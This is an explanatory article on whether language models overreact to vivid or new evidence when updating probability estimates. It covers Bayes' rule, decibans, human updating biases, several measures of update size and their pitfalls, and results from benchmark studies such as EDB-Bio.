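# Do language models overreact to vivid recent evidence when updating probability estimates?

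## How evidence should change a probability

Belief updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do a version of this whenever someone asks for a forecast and then gives them fresh news. Some news justifies a large revision and some almost none, and researchers disagree about whether models revise by the right amount.

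Studies disagree sharply about whether language models overreact to new evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models biological hypotheses along with results from related experiments, and every model they tested changed its probabilities too much. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports the same error in models that choose which experimental conditions to try next. But Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, showed models headlines about world events and found that they changed their forecasts much too little. These results could all be correct. Igoe and colleagues checked updates against whether each hypothesis turned out true, and their models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Yuan and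 colleagues compared updates with how a human crowd changed its forecasts, and used six open models with at most eight billion parameters. Whether models overreact therefore depends on the model, the task and the standard used to judge the updates.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual standard for a correct update is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are p/(1−p), where p is its probability, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The rule is then a single multiplication:

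posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability given to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability given to it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and then the bank's governor makes a gloomy speech. Suppose also that such speeches come before 60% of the meetings that end in a cut and 20% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds of a cut should rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%. Counting meetings gives the same answer. Of 100 such meetings, 20 end in a cut, and 12 of those follow a gloomy speech. The other 80 end without a cut, and 16 of those follow a gloomy speech. So 12 of the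 28 meetings that follow a gloomy speech end in a cut, which is 43%.

The rule also works backwards. Anyone who knows a forecaster's prior and posterior can calculate what likelihood ratio the forecaster acted as if the evidence had. Here are three answers to the same speech, all starting from 20%:

| Answer | Posterior odds | Implied likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence (decibans) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
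| 30% | 0.43 | about 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 43% (correct) | 0.75 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 2.33 | about 9 | 9.7 |

The last column gives the same information on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the final log-odds equal "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence", as I. J. Good put it in *Weight of Evidence*. The deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, comes from wartime codebreaking. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalled that Alan Turing named the ban after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the sheets on which his team added up its evidence. One deciban is a factor of about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that a person can feel. A factor of 2 is about 3 decibans, and a factor of 10 is 10.

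On this scale, the forecaster who said 70% treated the speech as about twice as much evidence as it was, and the one who said 30% treated it as about half as much. Measuring the error in percentage points would give a different impression, because the same evidence moves different priors by different amounts. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a prior of 50% to 75%, but raises 90% only to 96% and 1% only to 3%. Good illustrated this with an increase of 0.25, which requires modest evidence starting from 0.5, requires infinitely strong evidence starting from 0.75, and is impossible starting from 0.9.

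Adding up decibans also shows why the order of evidence shouldn't matter much. If two pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, their weights sum to the same total in either order. Good suggested that people check their judgment by imagining that the evidence had arrived in another order. The independence condition matters a lot for news, because ten articles about one poll are close to one piece of evidence. A forecaster who adds up ten full weights will end up far too confident, even if they judged each article perfectly.

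In practice, the hard part is estimating the likelihood ratio. The example uses a more precise figure than anyone has for how often governors give gloomy speeches when no rate cut follows. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using coins and dice, where the set-up determines the ratio, or by comparing updates with later outcomes or with other forecasters.

### Names for the errors

Overreaction is an update larger than the evidence justifies, like the answer of 70% above. Underreaction, which psychologists call conservatism, is an update in the right direction that is too small, like the answer of 30%.

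Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is before considering the specific evidence. When the prior is low, it looks like overreaction. A forecaster who ignored the 20% prior and started from even odds would answer 75% after the speech, which seems far too strong a response. If the prior were 80%, the correct answer would be 92%, but the same forecaster would still say 75%, lowering the estimate after evidence that favours the claim. An experiment that uses only low priors therefore can't distinguish the two errors.

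A recency effect is extra weight given to evidence only because it came last, and a primacy effect is extra weight given only because it came first. Today's poll usually deserves more weight than last month's because it measures opinion closer to the vote, but it is an error to give a piece of evidence more weight at the end of a list than the identical piece would get at the start.

Vividness covers the features that make evidence striking without making it more informative, such as drama, detail or emotion. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of human-like biases in language models, includes prompts about events that feel more likely than they are because they are "vivid, recent, or emotionally striking" and so easy to recall. A dramatic report can also be strong evidence, so to show that vividness itself has an effect, an experimenter has to change the drama while holding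 the likelihood ratio fixed. This is difficult because an added detail often carries some information.

### The level of a probability and the size of its change

A model's probabilities can be too low even when its updates are too large. Suppose half the claims in a set are true, but a model starts each one at 10%. After seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, it answers 40%. Someone starting from the true base rate would reach 67%, so the model appears to underreact. But the evidence justified only doubling the model's odds, which would have raised its probability from 10% to 18%, and the model multiplied them by six.

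Igoe and colleagues built their test so that experiments supported exactly half of the hypotheses. The models they tested without extra training tended to state probabilities below 50%, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence, but they also overreacted to individual results.

Good forecasts don't guarantee good updates either. One model that the same team trained for the task had their best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It scored 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, but its updates were still about 2.4 times as large as the outcomes justified. This can happen because the Brier score measures how close a forecast is to the outcome, and a forecast can be fairly close even if every update leading to it was too large. Studies that report only final accuracy therefore provide little evidence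 about overreaction.

### What psychologists found in people

Most of this vocabulary comes from experiments on human beings, and those experiments don't all point the same way either.

Early experiments found that people underreact to evidence. In a typical study, the experimenter describes bags holding different mixtures of coloured poker chips, draws chips from one of them, and asks for the probability that it is a particular bag. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968) summed up many such experiments. People changed their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but by too little. They needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should have. Evidence worth 4.8 decibans would move such a person by between 1 and 2.4 decibans, and the answer of 30% in the table shows underreaction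 at the milder end of that range. Edwards thought the main cause was that people understood what each chip meant by itself but failed to combine the chips properly. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that the shortfall did not depend on the prior, though it shrank when each observation was less informative.

A few years later, Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, reported something close to the opposite. They told one group that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. We can compare the groups without knowing how informative a sketch is, because its likelihood ratio is the same for both and cancels out. The second group's odds should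 therefore be (7/3)/(3/7), or 5.44, times the first group's. If the first group says 50%, the second should say 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

The participants could use a base rate. When asked about a man with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But one of the sketches, of a well-liked and able man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. Given irrelevant evidence, the participants ignored the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance, in this case by how much the man sounds like an engineer.

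Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes conservatism and base-rate neglect as opposite patterns of behaviour, with estimates staying too close to the prior in conservatism and ending up too far from it in base-rate neglect. Shavit also notes that when someone moves too little, we can't tell from the answer alone whether they gave the prior too much weight or the evidence too little, an ambiguity that carries over to machines.

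One attempt to fit both patterns together comes from Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, noted that people are often overconfident and yet commonly conservative when they update step by step. Their proposal, in the summary by Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, is that people attend too much to the strength of information, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how statistically reliable it is. ("Weight" here is narrower than the weight of evidence measured in decibans.)

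Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and we want to know which. Five heads in five tosses looks more striking than thirty heads in fifty, but it is weaker evidence for the 60% coin, with a likelihood ratio of about 7.6 compared with about 58. Someone who judges by the proportion of heads will overrate the short run relative to the long one. This tendency is probably the finding about people that is closest to the worry about vivid news, since a single dramatic report is often a small sample.

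Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to find by their first letter, and 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters. Frequent things are usually easier to recall, so this shortcut often works, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. I would be cautious about applying this finding to language models.

 

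The participants searched their memories, whereas a model that reads a news story has the text in its prompt. The comparison is therefore an analogy, and we would need separate evidence that the two cases are alike.

People can also underreact to evidence in one task and overreact to the same evidence in another. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants signals about imaginary firms. When the participants judged whether a firm was good or bad, they underreacted in 61% of their answers. When they used the same signals to forecast the firm's next result, they overreacted in 54%.

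### What counts as a model's belief

In this literature, a model's "belief" is a probability, and the word implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life. The simplest way to get this probability is to ask the model for it, and most of the debate concerns probabilities stated this way.

Researchers can instead take the estimate from the model's output probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a test in which the model is given a record of coin tosses and must answer H or T for the next one, and the experimenters compare the probabilities of H and T as the first token of the reply. This works well when the answer is one letter. For longer answers, Yuan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the reply's tokens, but that average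 partly measures the model's confidence in its wording. They found that neither this method nor the model's stated numbers were clearly better at matching human forecasters.

Small updates are also hard to measure from stated numbers. Yuan and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, and near 20% one step on such a scale is more than two decibans, so a model could not register weaker evidence. Sampling adds noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second run, and subtracting one noisy number from another can obscure a small change.

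Still, the numbers that models state seem to be related to how they act. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, models' stated beliefs correlated well with the experiments they then chose.

### How a forecasting system reads the news

A model's built-in knowledge stops at the date its training data ends. To forecast current events, it needs a second program that searches for news and adds what it finds to the prompt.

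Yuan and colleagues tested how a model updates on news, using yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. They treated a user's comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, and searched Google for articles from the week before it. They collected up to 100 articles, ranked them by how closely their meaning matched the comment, and by default kept the top one. They built 1,613 pairs of questions and news items this way. For each pair, the model answered the question twice, once with the question's opening date and no news, and once with the article's date and headline. Both prompts told the model to use only information available by the stated date, because later knowledge might reveal the outcome. The researchers treated the difference between the two answers as the model's update and compared it with the change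 in the community forecast over the same period.

In this arrangement the model never sees its earlier forecast. The researchers measured this "prior" in a separate run, so the model can't deliberately make a small adjustment to it. A system can put the earlier forecast in the prompt, but this risks anchoring the model to that number.

The search step also affects which evidence is available. A headline does not come with a likelihood ratio, and the search program has already selected it from many articles for its relevance. Periods without news are harder to find by searching. If a bill has to pass by December and nothing happens in October, its chances have fallen, but there may be no article reporting this.

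## How to tell whether an update is too large or too small

Researchers can judge whether a forecast moved by the right amount in five ways. They can build a task in which they know the right answer, check updates against later outcomes, look for revisions that were predictable in advance, compare how much the forecast moved with how much its uncertainty fell, or use human forecasters' revisions as the standard. Each method can mislead in a different way, and studies that use different methods can reach different conclusions about the same model.

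### Tasks with a known answer

If the experimenter chooses both the prior and the likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior. We can then divide the weight of evidence the model acted on by the weight that was really there:

response ratio = [log-odds(posterior) − log-odds(prior)] / log(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 1 means the update is the right size, a ratio above 1 means overreaction, and a ratio between 0 and 1 means underreaction. A negative ratio means the model moved its estimate in the wrong direction. The forecaster who went from 20% to 70% after the gloomy speech has a ratio of about 2.

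The same approach works for forecasts of quantities. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave an open model, Qwen3-32B, artificial series of numbers and asked it to predict the next ones. In the simplest series, each new value is ρ times the last value plus random noise, so the best forecast is ρ times the last value. The forecast should therefore ignore the last value when ρ is 0 and equal it when ρ is 1.

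Even here the standard can be slightly unfair. The benchmark forecast uses the true ρ, while the model has to estimate ρ from 40 past values, so even a perfect statistician would miss the benchmark by a little. In probability tasks, the model may not use the prior it is given. If a prompt states a base rate of 20% but the model answers 35% before seeing any evidence, its response ratio depends on which number the experimenter counts as the prior. The larger worry is that good performance may not carry over, since a model that can do the arithmetic in a dice problem it recognises from textbooks tells us little about how it would weigh a news story.

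### Checking updates against outcomes

For most real questions, the correct posterior is unknown, but many questions are eventually resolved. If a forecaster raises its estimate from 20% to 70% on each of 100 questions and only 43 of the events happen, the updates were too large on average, though no single outcome could have shown this.

Economists test for this by regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, used the method on professional forecasts of growth, inflation, interest rates and similar quantities. For probabilities, the equation is:

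outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + error

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster uses information properly, b is zero because revisions don't predict later errors. In the example above, upward revisions of 50 points are followed by an average error of −27 points. Across many revisions in both directions, that pattern makes b negative, which signals overreaction. A forecaster who goes only from 20% to 30% has an average error of +13 points after a revision of +10. That pattern makes b positive, which signals underreaction. Gao and colleagues also ran this regression on their artificial series, and b ranged from −0.46 when ρ was 0 to −0.26 when ρ was 1.

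The regression can mislead when it pools forecasters who differ in optimism. Bordalo and colleagues explain that a permanent optimist tends to receive bad news and revise downward, but still forecasts too high. Negative revisions then occur alongside negative errors, which looks like underreaction even if the optimist handles each piece of news correctly. The same could happen in a study that pools several language models.

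The update slope β, which Igoe and colleagues used on biological hypotheses, applies the same idea to log-odds. They calculated the weight of evidence for every update and sorted the updates into five groups, from the most negative to the most positive. For each group, they worked out the odds that the hypotheses were true and compared them with the odds after near-zero updates from similar starting probabilities. If a group's updates averaged 5 decibans more than the near-zero group's, the odds of truth should also be 5 decibans higher. The slope summarises all the groups:

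β = Σ(x × ψ) / Σ(x²)

Here x is a group's average update and ψ is the difference in the odds of truth, both measured in decibans relative to the near-zero group. A β of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a β of 0.5 means they were twice as large as the outcomes justified. The trained model whose updates were about 2.4 times too large had a β of 0.41. Igoe and colleagues note that β − 1 is the log-odds counterpart of the economists' b.

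Because β compares updates from similar starting points, a model with poor priors can still get a β of 1 if it weighs the evidence correctly. But β mostly misses base-rate neglect. A model that gives its prior too little weight shifts every update from a given starting point by the same number of decibans, and the comparison with near-zero updates cancels that shift. The estimate also leaves out updates of exactly zero, which made up 1% to 68% of updates, depending on the model. A model that didn't update at all on most of the evidence but updated correctly on the rest would therefore still get a β of 1.

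### Predictable changes of mind

Some questions take years to resolve, and some never do. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a test that needs no outcomes. It relies on the martingale property, the rule that a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next update. Anyone who expects to give a higher probability tomorrow already has a reason to give it today. The test is a regression of updates on priors:

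Δb = β₁ × prior + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score, β₁, differs from the update slope β. A positive score means high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means probabilities tend to move back towards the middle.

An example shows why overreaction would cause estimates to drift towards the middle on average. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a test gives the right result 75% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and turns up 35% of the time. A correct forecaster ends at 43% after a positive result and 8% after a negative one, and the average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 20%. A forecaster who counts the result twice ends at 69% or 3%, for an average of 26%. One who counts it at half its weight ends at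 30% or 13%, for an average of 19%. The shifts are mirrored for a claim that starts at 80%. In a data set with equal numbers of both priors, the forecaster who counts the evidence twice has a Martingale Score of −0.20, and the one who counts it at half weight has a score of only +0.04.

So the score is much less sensitive to this kind of underreaction than to the matching overreaction. It can't detect the most extreme underreaction at all, because a model that never changes its answer scores exactly zero.

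Bad priors can also distort the score. Suppose a model starts half its claims at 10% and the other half at 90%, but half the claims in each group are true. If it applies the 75% test with the right likelihood ratio, its average answers move to 14% and 86%. Its score is −0.11, which looks like mild overreaction even though the only error is in the priors.

An earlier test avoids this problem by having the model generate the evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, compared a model's direct prediction of a data point with its average prediction after inventing further data. Invented data contain no new information, so the two predictions should agree whatever the model's prior. On simple artificial data, models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 passed the test in some settings when the runs of invented data were short, but their predictions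 drifted over longer runs. A model that passes is consistent with itself but could still misjudge real evidence.

Studies also define "update" differently. He et al. treated the view a model expressed at the start of its answer as the prior and the view at the end as the posterior, and used a second model to identify both from the text. When the model receives no new evidence in between, the score measures how its own reasoning changes its opinion.

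### Excess movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for forecasts that change many times. The idea is that someone who keeps changing their mind should be learning something. For each path of probabilities, the test uses two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)² over all steps

uncertainty = p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%

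Excess movement is the total movement minus the uncertainty removed between the start and the end. Here is the calculation for a forecast that goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, then to 90%:

| Step | Squared movement | Uncertainty removed | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 40% to 90% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

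For a rational forecaster with an accurate prior, the average excess is zero, whatever the kind of evidence. The excess at each step equals (2 × old − 1) × (old − new). The first factor is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so their product also averages zero.

The path in the table has a large positive excess, but that doesn't prove the forecaster made a mistake. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% and sees two results from the 75% test can have a positive or negative excess. If the results agree, which happens five times in eight, the forecast goes to 75% and then 90%, or to 25% and then 10%, and the excess is −0.075. If they disagree, the forecast goes to 75% or 25% and then back to 50%, and the excess is +0.125. Over many repetitions, a rational forecaster's excess averages out to zero, while an overreacting forecaster's average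 stays positive.

A single path is suspicious only if its movement is very large. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, Augenblick and Rabin showed that a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. The path in the table would finish at 0.51 if the event happened. If it didn't, the final drop from 90% to zero would bring the total to 1.31, which is borderline. Very small movement on one path doesn't prove that the forecaster updated too little. If a candidate wins by avoiding a scandal every day for a year, a rational observer's estimate rises in many tiny steps, which add up to little movement.

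With many paths, researchers can divide average movement by average uncertainty removed. A result of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the standard significance test only when total movement in the data is at least 3.

The test can't detect errors in updates that start at exactly 50%. The first row of the table would show zero excess even if the forecast had jumped to 99%, because the factor (2 × old − 1) is zero. A forecaster who always went from 50% to 75%, whatever the evidence, would pass. This matters for artificial tasks, which often start with two equally likely possibilities. A model that never updates also passes, as it does with the Martingale Score. The test also doesn't distinguish between different errors. In Augenblick and Rabin's analysis of a single signal, both overreaction and base-rate neglect produce excess movement. Over a long sequence of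 signals, overreaction leaves a forecaster too certain and base-rate neglect leaves them not certain enough, but checking that requires knowing the correct posterior.

### How noise imitates overreaction

Random variation in a model's answers obscures small changes and makes a rational forecaster look as if it overreacts. Using a second model to extract probabilities from text adds more errors.

If the noise in each measured probability has variance σ², it adds an average of 2σ² to the squared movement of each update, because each change involves two noisy measurements. Suppose a model's real estimate stays at 60% through 50 updates, but its answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The noise alone adds 50 × 2 × 0.0025, or 0.25, which is as much movement as a question starting at 50% should produce by the time it resolves. The noise doesn't change the average amount of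 uncertainty removed, so all of the added movement counts as excess.

Noise also pushes the Martingale Score below zero, because an answer that happens to come out high will probably be followed by a lower one. For a rational forecaster, the score tends towards:

−σ² / (variance of the true probabilities + σ²)

If the standard deviation is 20 points for the true probabilities and 10 points for the noise, the score is −0.20, the same as for the forecaster above who counted all the evidence twice.

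*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, published in September 2026, gives a correction for both measures. For the Martingale Score, the researchers replace the usual slope with one that uses the probability from a step earlier:

corrected score = Cov(b at t+1 − b at t, b at t−1) / Cov(b at t, b at t−1)

Here b is the measured probability and Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. In the ordinary regression, the noise in the current probability appears on both sides of the equation with opposite signs, which creates the false negative slope. The noise in the earlier probability doesn't appear in the current or next probability, so the false relationship disappears.

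They estimate how much noise adds to excess movement and subtract it. Two consecutive changes share the measurement in the middle. If that measurement is too high by chance, the first change comes out too high and the second too low. For a rational forecaster, the product of consecutive changes therefore averages −σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Multiplying that average by −2 gives the amount to subtract at each step.

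The team tested the correction on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noise added to its probabilities. Without correction, the agent's Martingale Score was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024 per step, so it appeared to overreact on both measures. With correction, the values were 0.002 and −0.001, neither distinguishable from zero.

The correction assumes that the noise averages zero and is independent from one answer to the next. A model that overreacts to one result and reverses itself after the next produces the same pattern of opposite changes as noise, so the movement correction would subtract part of the real overreaction. The corrected Martingale Score needs three consecutive probabilities, which a simple before-and-after study doesn't have, but asking for the first probability twice, in separate runs, would serve the same purpose.

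The outcome-based measures have a similar problem. If the new forecast is too high by chance, the revision is too large and the error is too low, which pushes the economists' b down. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors in forecasts for one date with revisions of forecasts for another, and still found overreaction. Noise also pulls β towards zero, because some of a model's apparent updates are random. If half the variation in the updates of a perfectly calibrated model were noise, its β would be roughly 0.5. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and they averaged four answers per question when measuring accuracy but used only one answer at each step when measuring updates. But their model with a β of 0.41 always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so sampling noise can't explain its result.

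Noise lowers the Martingale Score, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues report, and their uncorrected figures probably understate entrenchment.

It can also make sense to leave some noise in. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that very large random errors may be better seen as a departure from rationality to detect than as a nuisance to remove. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, since a forecast that jumps around for no reason is defective. But averaging several answers would remedy that defect, whereas it wouldn't help a model that gives too much weight to evidence.

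### Whether a crowd is a fair standard

The fifth yardstick compares a model's revision, Δp, with the revision a human crowd made over the same period, Δh. Yuan and colleagues measured how often the two had the same direction, and how far apart they were:

mean squared difference = average of (Δp − Δh)²

This second measure doesn't show whether a model moved too much or too little. If the crowd moves by 10 points, a model that doesn't move and one that moves by 20 points in the same direction both get 0.01. The size of an update also depends on the scale. Yuan and colleagues convert the crowd's probabilities to a score on which a rise from 50% to 90% counts as 0.20, so comparing sizes is fair only if the model's probabilities are converted the same way.

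They argue that a forecast made months in advance should be compared with the crowd's forecast rather than the outcome. If an unlikely event happens, scoring against the outcome rewards a model that gave it 100% and penalises one that was sensibly uncertain. The crowd's forecast is an estimate of what was reasonable to believe at the time.

This is a good objection to judging an update by one outcome, but not to averaging over many. If events of a certain kind happen 43% of the time, always answering 100% gives an average Brier score of 0.57, while always answering 43% gives 0.245, and lower is better. Sensible uncertainty therefore scores better without anyone having to decide in advance what is sensible. The main drawback is that this method needs many outcomes. One surprising election can settle dozens of questions at once, so even a large set of questions may contain few independent tests.

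A crowd can also move by the wrong amount. Bordalo and colleagues studied 22 series of economic forecasts and ran the error-on-revision regression on individual forecasters and on their average. Individuals mostly overreacted, with a negative b in 14 series, while the average mostly underreacted, with a positive b in 17. For nominal GDP, b was −0.22 for individuals and +0.56 for the average. They explain that each forecaster overreacts to their own information but doesn't react to what the others know, so the average adjusts slowly to each piece of news. A model that matched such a crowd would also underreact, so a larger update than the crowd's might be right.

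It is unclear how far this applies to Metaculus, where the community forecast updates continuously. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% too much movement among more than three thousand individual forecasters of world events, but in the sports betting market Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after they removed very rapid price changes. Yuan and colleagues cite Metaculus's record, in which roughly half of the observed frequencies fell within a 90% credible interval around perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated crowd should have about 90% of them in that range, so this is weaker support than it sounds. The record also covers only the level of the forecasts, not the size of the revisions.

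The crowd and the model also have different evidence, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reproduce exactly what the forecasters had read. If the crowd responded to a whole week of events and the model was given one headline, the model should often move less than the crowd. It should move more if the crowd had already adjusted its forecast in response to earlier rumours of the news.

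Outcomes are therefore a better standard than the crowd for judging the size of an update when there are enough independent questions. The crowd is most useful for questions that haven't resolved, and researchers could make it a more trustworthy standard by first testing its revisions against outcomes. The table lists the errors each method can detect.

| Yardstick | Overreaction | Underreaction | Base-rate neglect | Errors starting from exactly 50% |
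| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known posterior | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the task varies the prior | Yes |
| Outcomes: update slope β | Yes | Yes, except updates of zero | Mostly not | Yes |
| Outcomes: error on revision | Yes | Yes | Looks like overreaction | Yes |
| Martingale Score | Yes | Weakly, and not if the model never moves | Looks like overreaction | No |
| Excess movement | Yes | Yes, but not if the model never moves | Looks like overreaction | No |
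| Crowd revisions | Only if the crowd is right | Only if the crowd is right | Not separately | Only if the crowd is right |

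## The case that language models overreact

The strongest evidence for overreaction comes from EDB-Bio, a benchmark by Igoe and colleagues. It contains about 96,000 biological hypotheses that real experiments had already tested, so the researchers could check every update against an outcome. Economists have found a similar error in language models that forecast stock returns and artificial series of numbers, although larger models did better in one of their experiments.

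### A test built from real experiments

Each item in EDB-Bio starts from one published measurement. The researchers turn it into a hypothesis, hide the result, and show the model up to 16 results from other experiments. The model then states the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. The measurements come from three areas of biology:

| Source | Hypothesis | What counts as support | Closely related evidence |
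| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tahoe-100M (drugs and gene activity in cancer cells) | Drug D raises, or lowers, the activity of gene G in cell line C | A significant change in that direction, by a factor of at least about 1.4 | The same drug and gene in another cell line |
| DepMap (gene knockouts in cancer cells) | Cell line C depends on gene G to grow | Removing G harms growth at least half as much as removing a typical essential gene, and the dependency is probably real | The same gene removed from a similar cell line |
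| GWAS Catalog (genetic associations in people) | Genetic variant S shifts trait T in a stated direction | An association in that direction with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Another variant in the same gene, linked to the same trait |

For example, one hypothesis is that the melanoma drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in the cancer cell line SNU-1. In the first result, the drug lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells. In the second, it raised the activity by a similar amount in a line of skin cells. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis, but neither result was strong evidence by itself, because the drug affects this gene differently in different cells.

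Much of the evidence in EDB-Bio is weak in this way. The researchers aimed for pools in which about 60% of the results were related to the hypothesis, and deliberately filled the rest with unrelated ones. In the Tahoe data, 88% of the results shown are inconclusive. A good forecaster should therefore barely change its estimate after reading most of the results.

To measure updates, Igoe and colleagues took 256 hypotheses from each area and wrote 17 prompts for each one. The first prompt contains no evidence, the next contains one result, and so on up to 16. The change in the model's answer from one prompt to the next is its update on the added result, which gives 12,288 updates per model. As in Yuan and colleagues' test, the model never sees its earlier answers. The team queried Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol in July and August 2026, with reasoning effort set to high.

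### Updates up to eight times too large

Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested had an update slope β below 1, which indicates overreaction. The lowest slope was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without written reasoning. Its updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. If a model with this slope moves its estimate from 50% to 86%, the evidence justifies a move to only about 56%.

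The slopes of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol lay between 0.13 and 0.89, the slope of a version of Qwen3 that the team had trained on the benchmark. Only that version of Qwen3 had a 95% confidence interval that included 1. The intervals for both commercial models lay entirely below 1, so chance in the choice of hypotheses is unlikely to explain their overreaction.

The largest updates have the most influence on the slope β, so a model could handle minor evidence well and still get a low β.

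The models did understand which way the evidence pointed. On average, each one raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after contrary results, and moved only a little after inconclusive ones. (The genetic associations provided no contrary results, so this comparison uses the other two areas.)

GPT-5.6-Sol was also good at combining conflicting results. Igoe and colleagues took a supporting result and reversed its direction to create a conflicting one, then showed models each result alone and both together. If a model adds up evidence consistently, the pair should shift its estimate by the sum of the two separate shifts. GPT-5.6-Sol missed that sum by 0.26 decibans, compared with 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. GPT-5.6-Sol therefore seems to combine evidence well but give single pieces too much weight, which is the opposite of the problem Edwards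 described in people.

Models can also make updates too large by giving too much weight to less relevant evidence. Biologists ranked the types of evidence in each area by relevance to the hypothesis. On the Tahoe data, Claude Opus 5 gave unusually large weight to summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome, which the biologists ranked below direct measurements of the gene in question. On the genetic data, every model gave too much weight to findings about the same variant and other traits. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings could be partly wrong.

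A model can make large updates and still end up close to its starting estimate. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.39 decibans towards the truth, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and less than any other model tested. A classifier that the team had trained on the benchmark moved 3.65 decibans after the same results, so they contained more information than Claude Opus 5 used. Its individual updates were too large for the information they carried, but presumably many of them went in the wrong direction or cancelled out. Comparing only its first and last answers could therefore hide the overreaction.

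### Low probabilities and large updates

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also stated probabilities that were too low overall. This can happen even when models make large updates, because overreactions in opposite directions can cancel out.

Suppose a model starts at 15% on a hypothesis from a set in which half are true. It reads a supporting result worth 2 decibans, treats it as worth 5, and moves to 36% instead of 22%. It then overreacts by the same amount to a contrary result of equal strength and returns to 15%. Both updates were two and a half times the correct size in decibans, yet the probability stayed well below the 50% base rate.

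The models' accuracy scores are consistent with overreaction. Given one true and one false hypothesis picked at random, Claude Opus 5 gives the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%, so both can tell better hypotheses from worse ones. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

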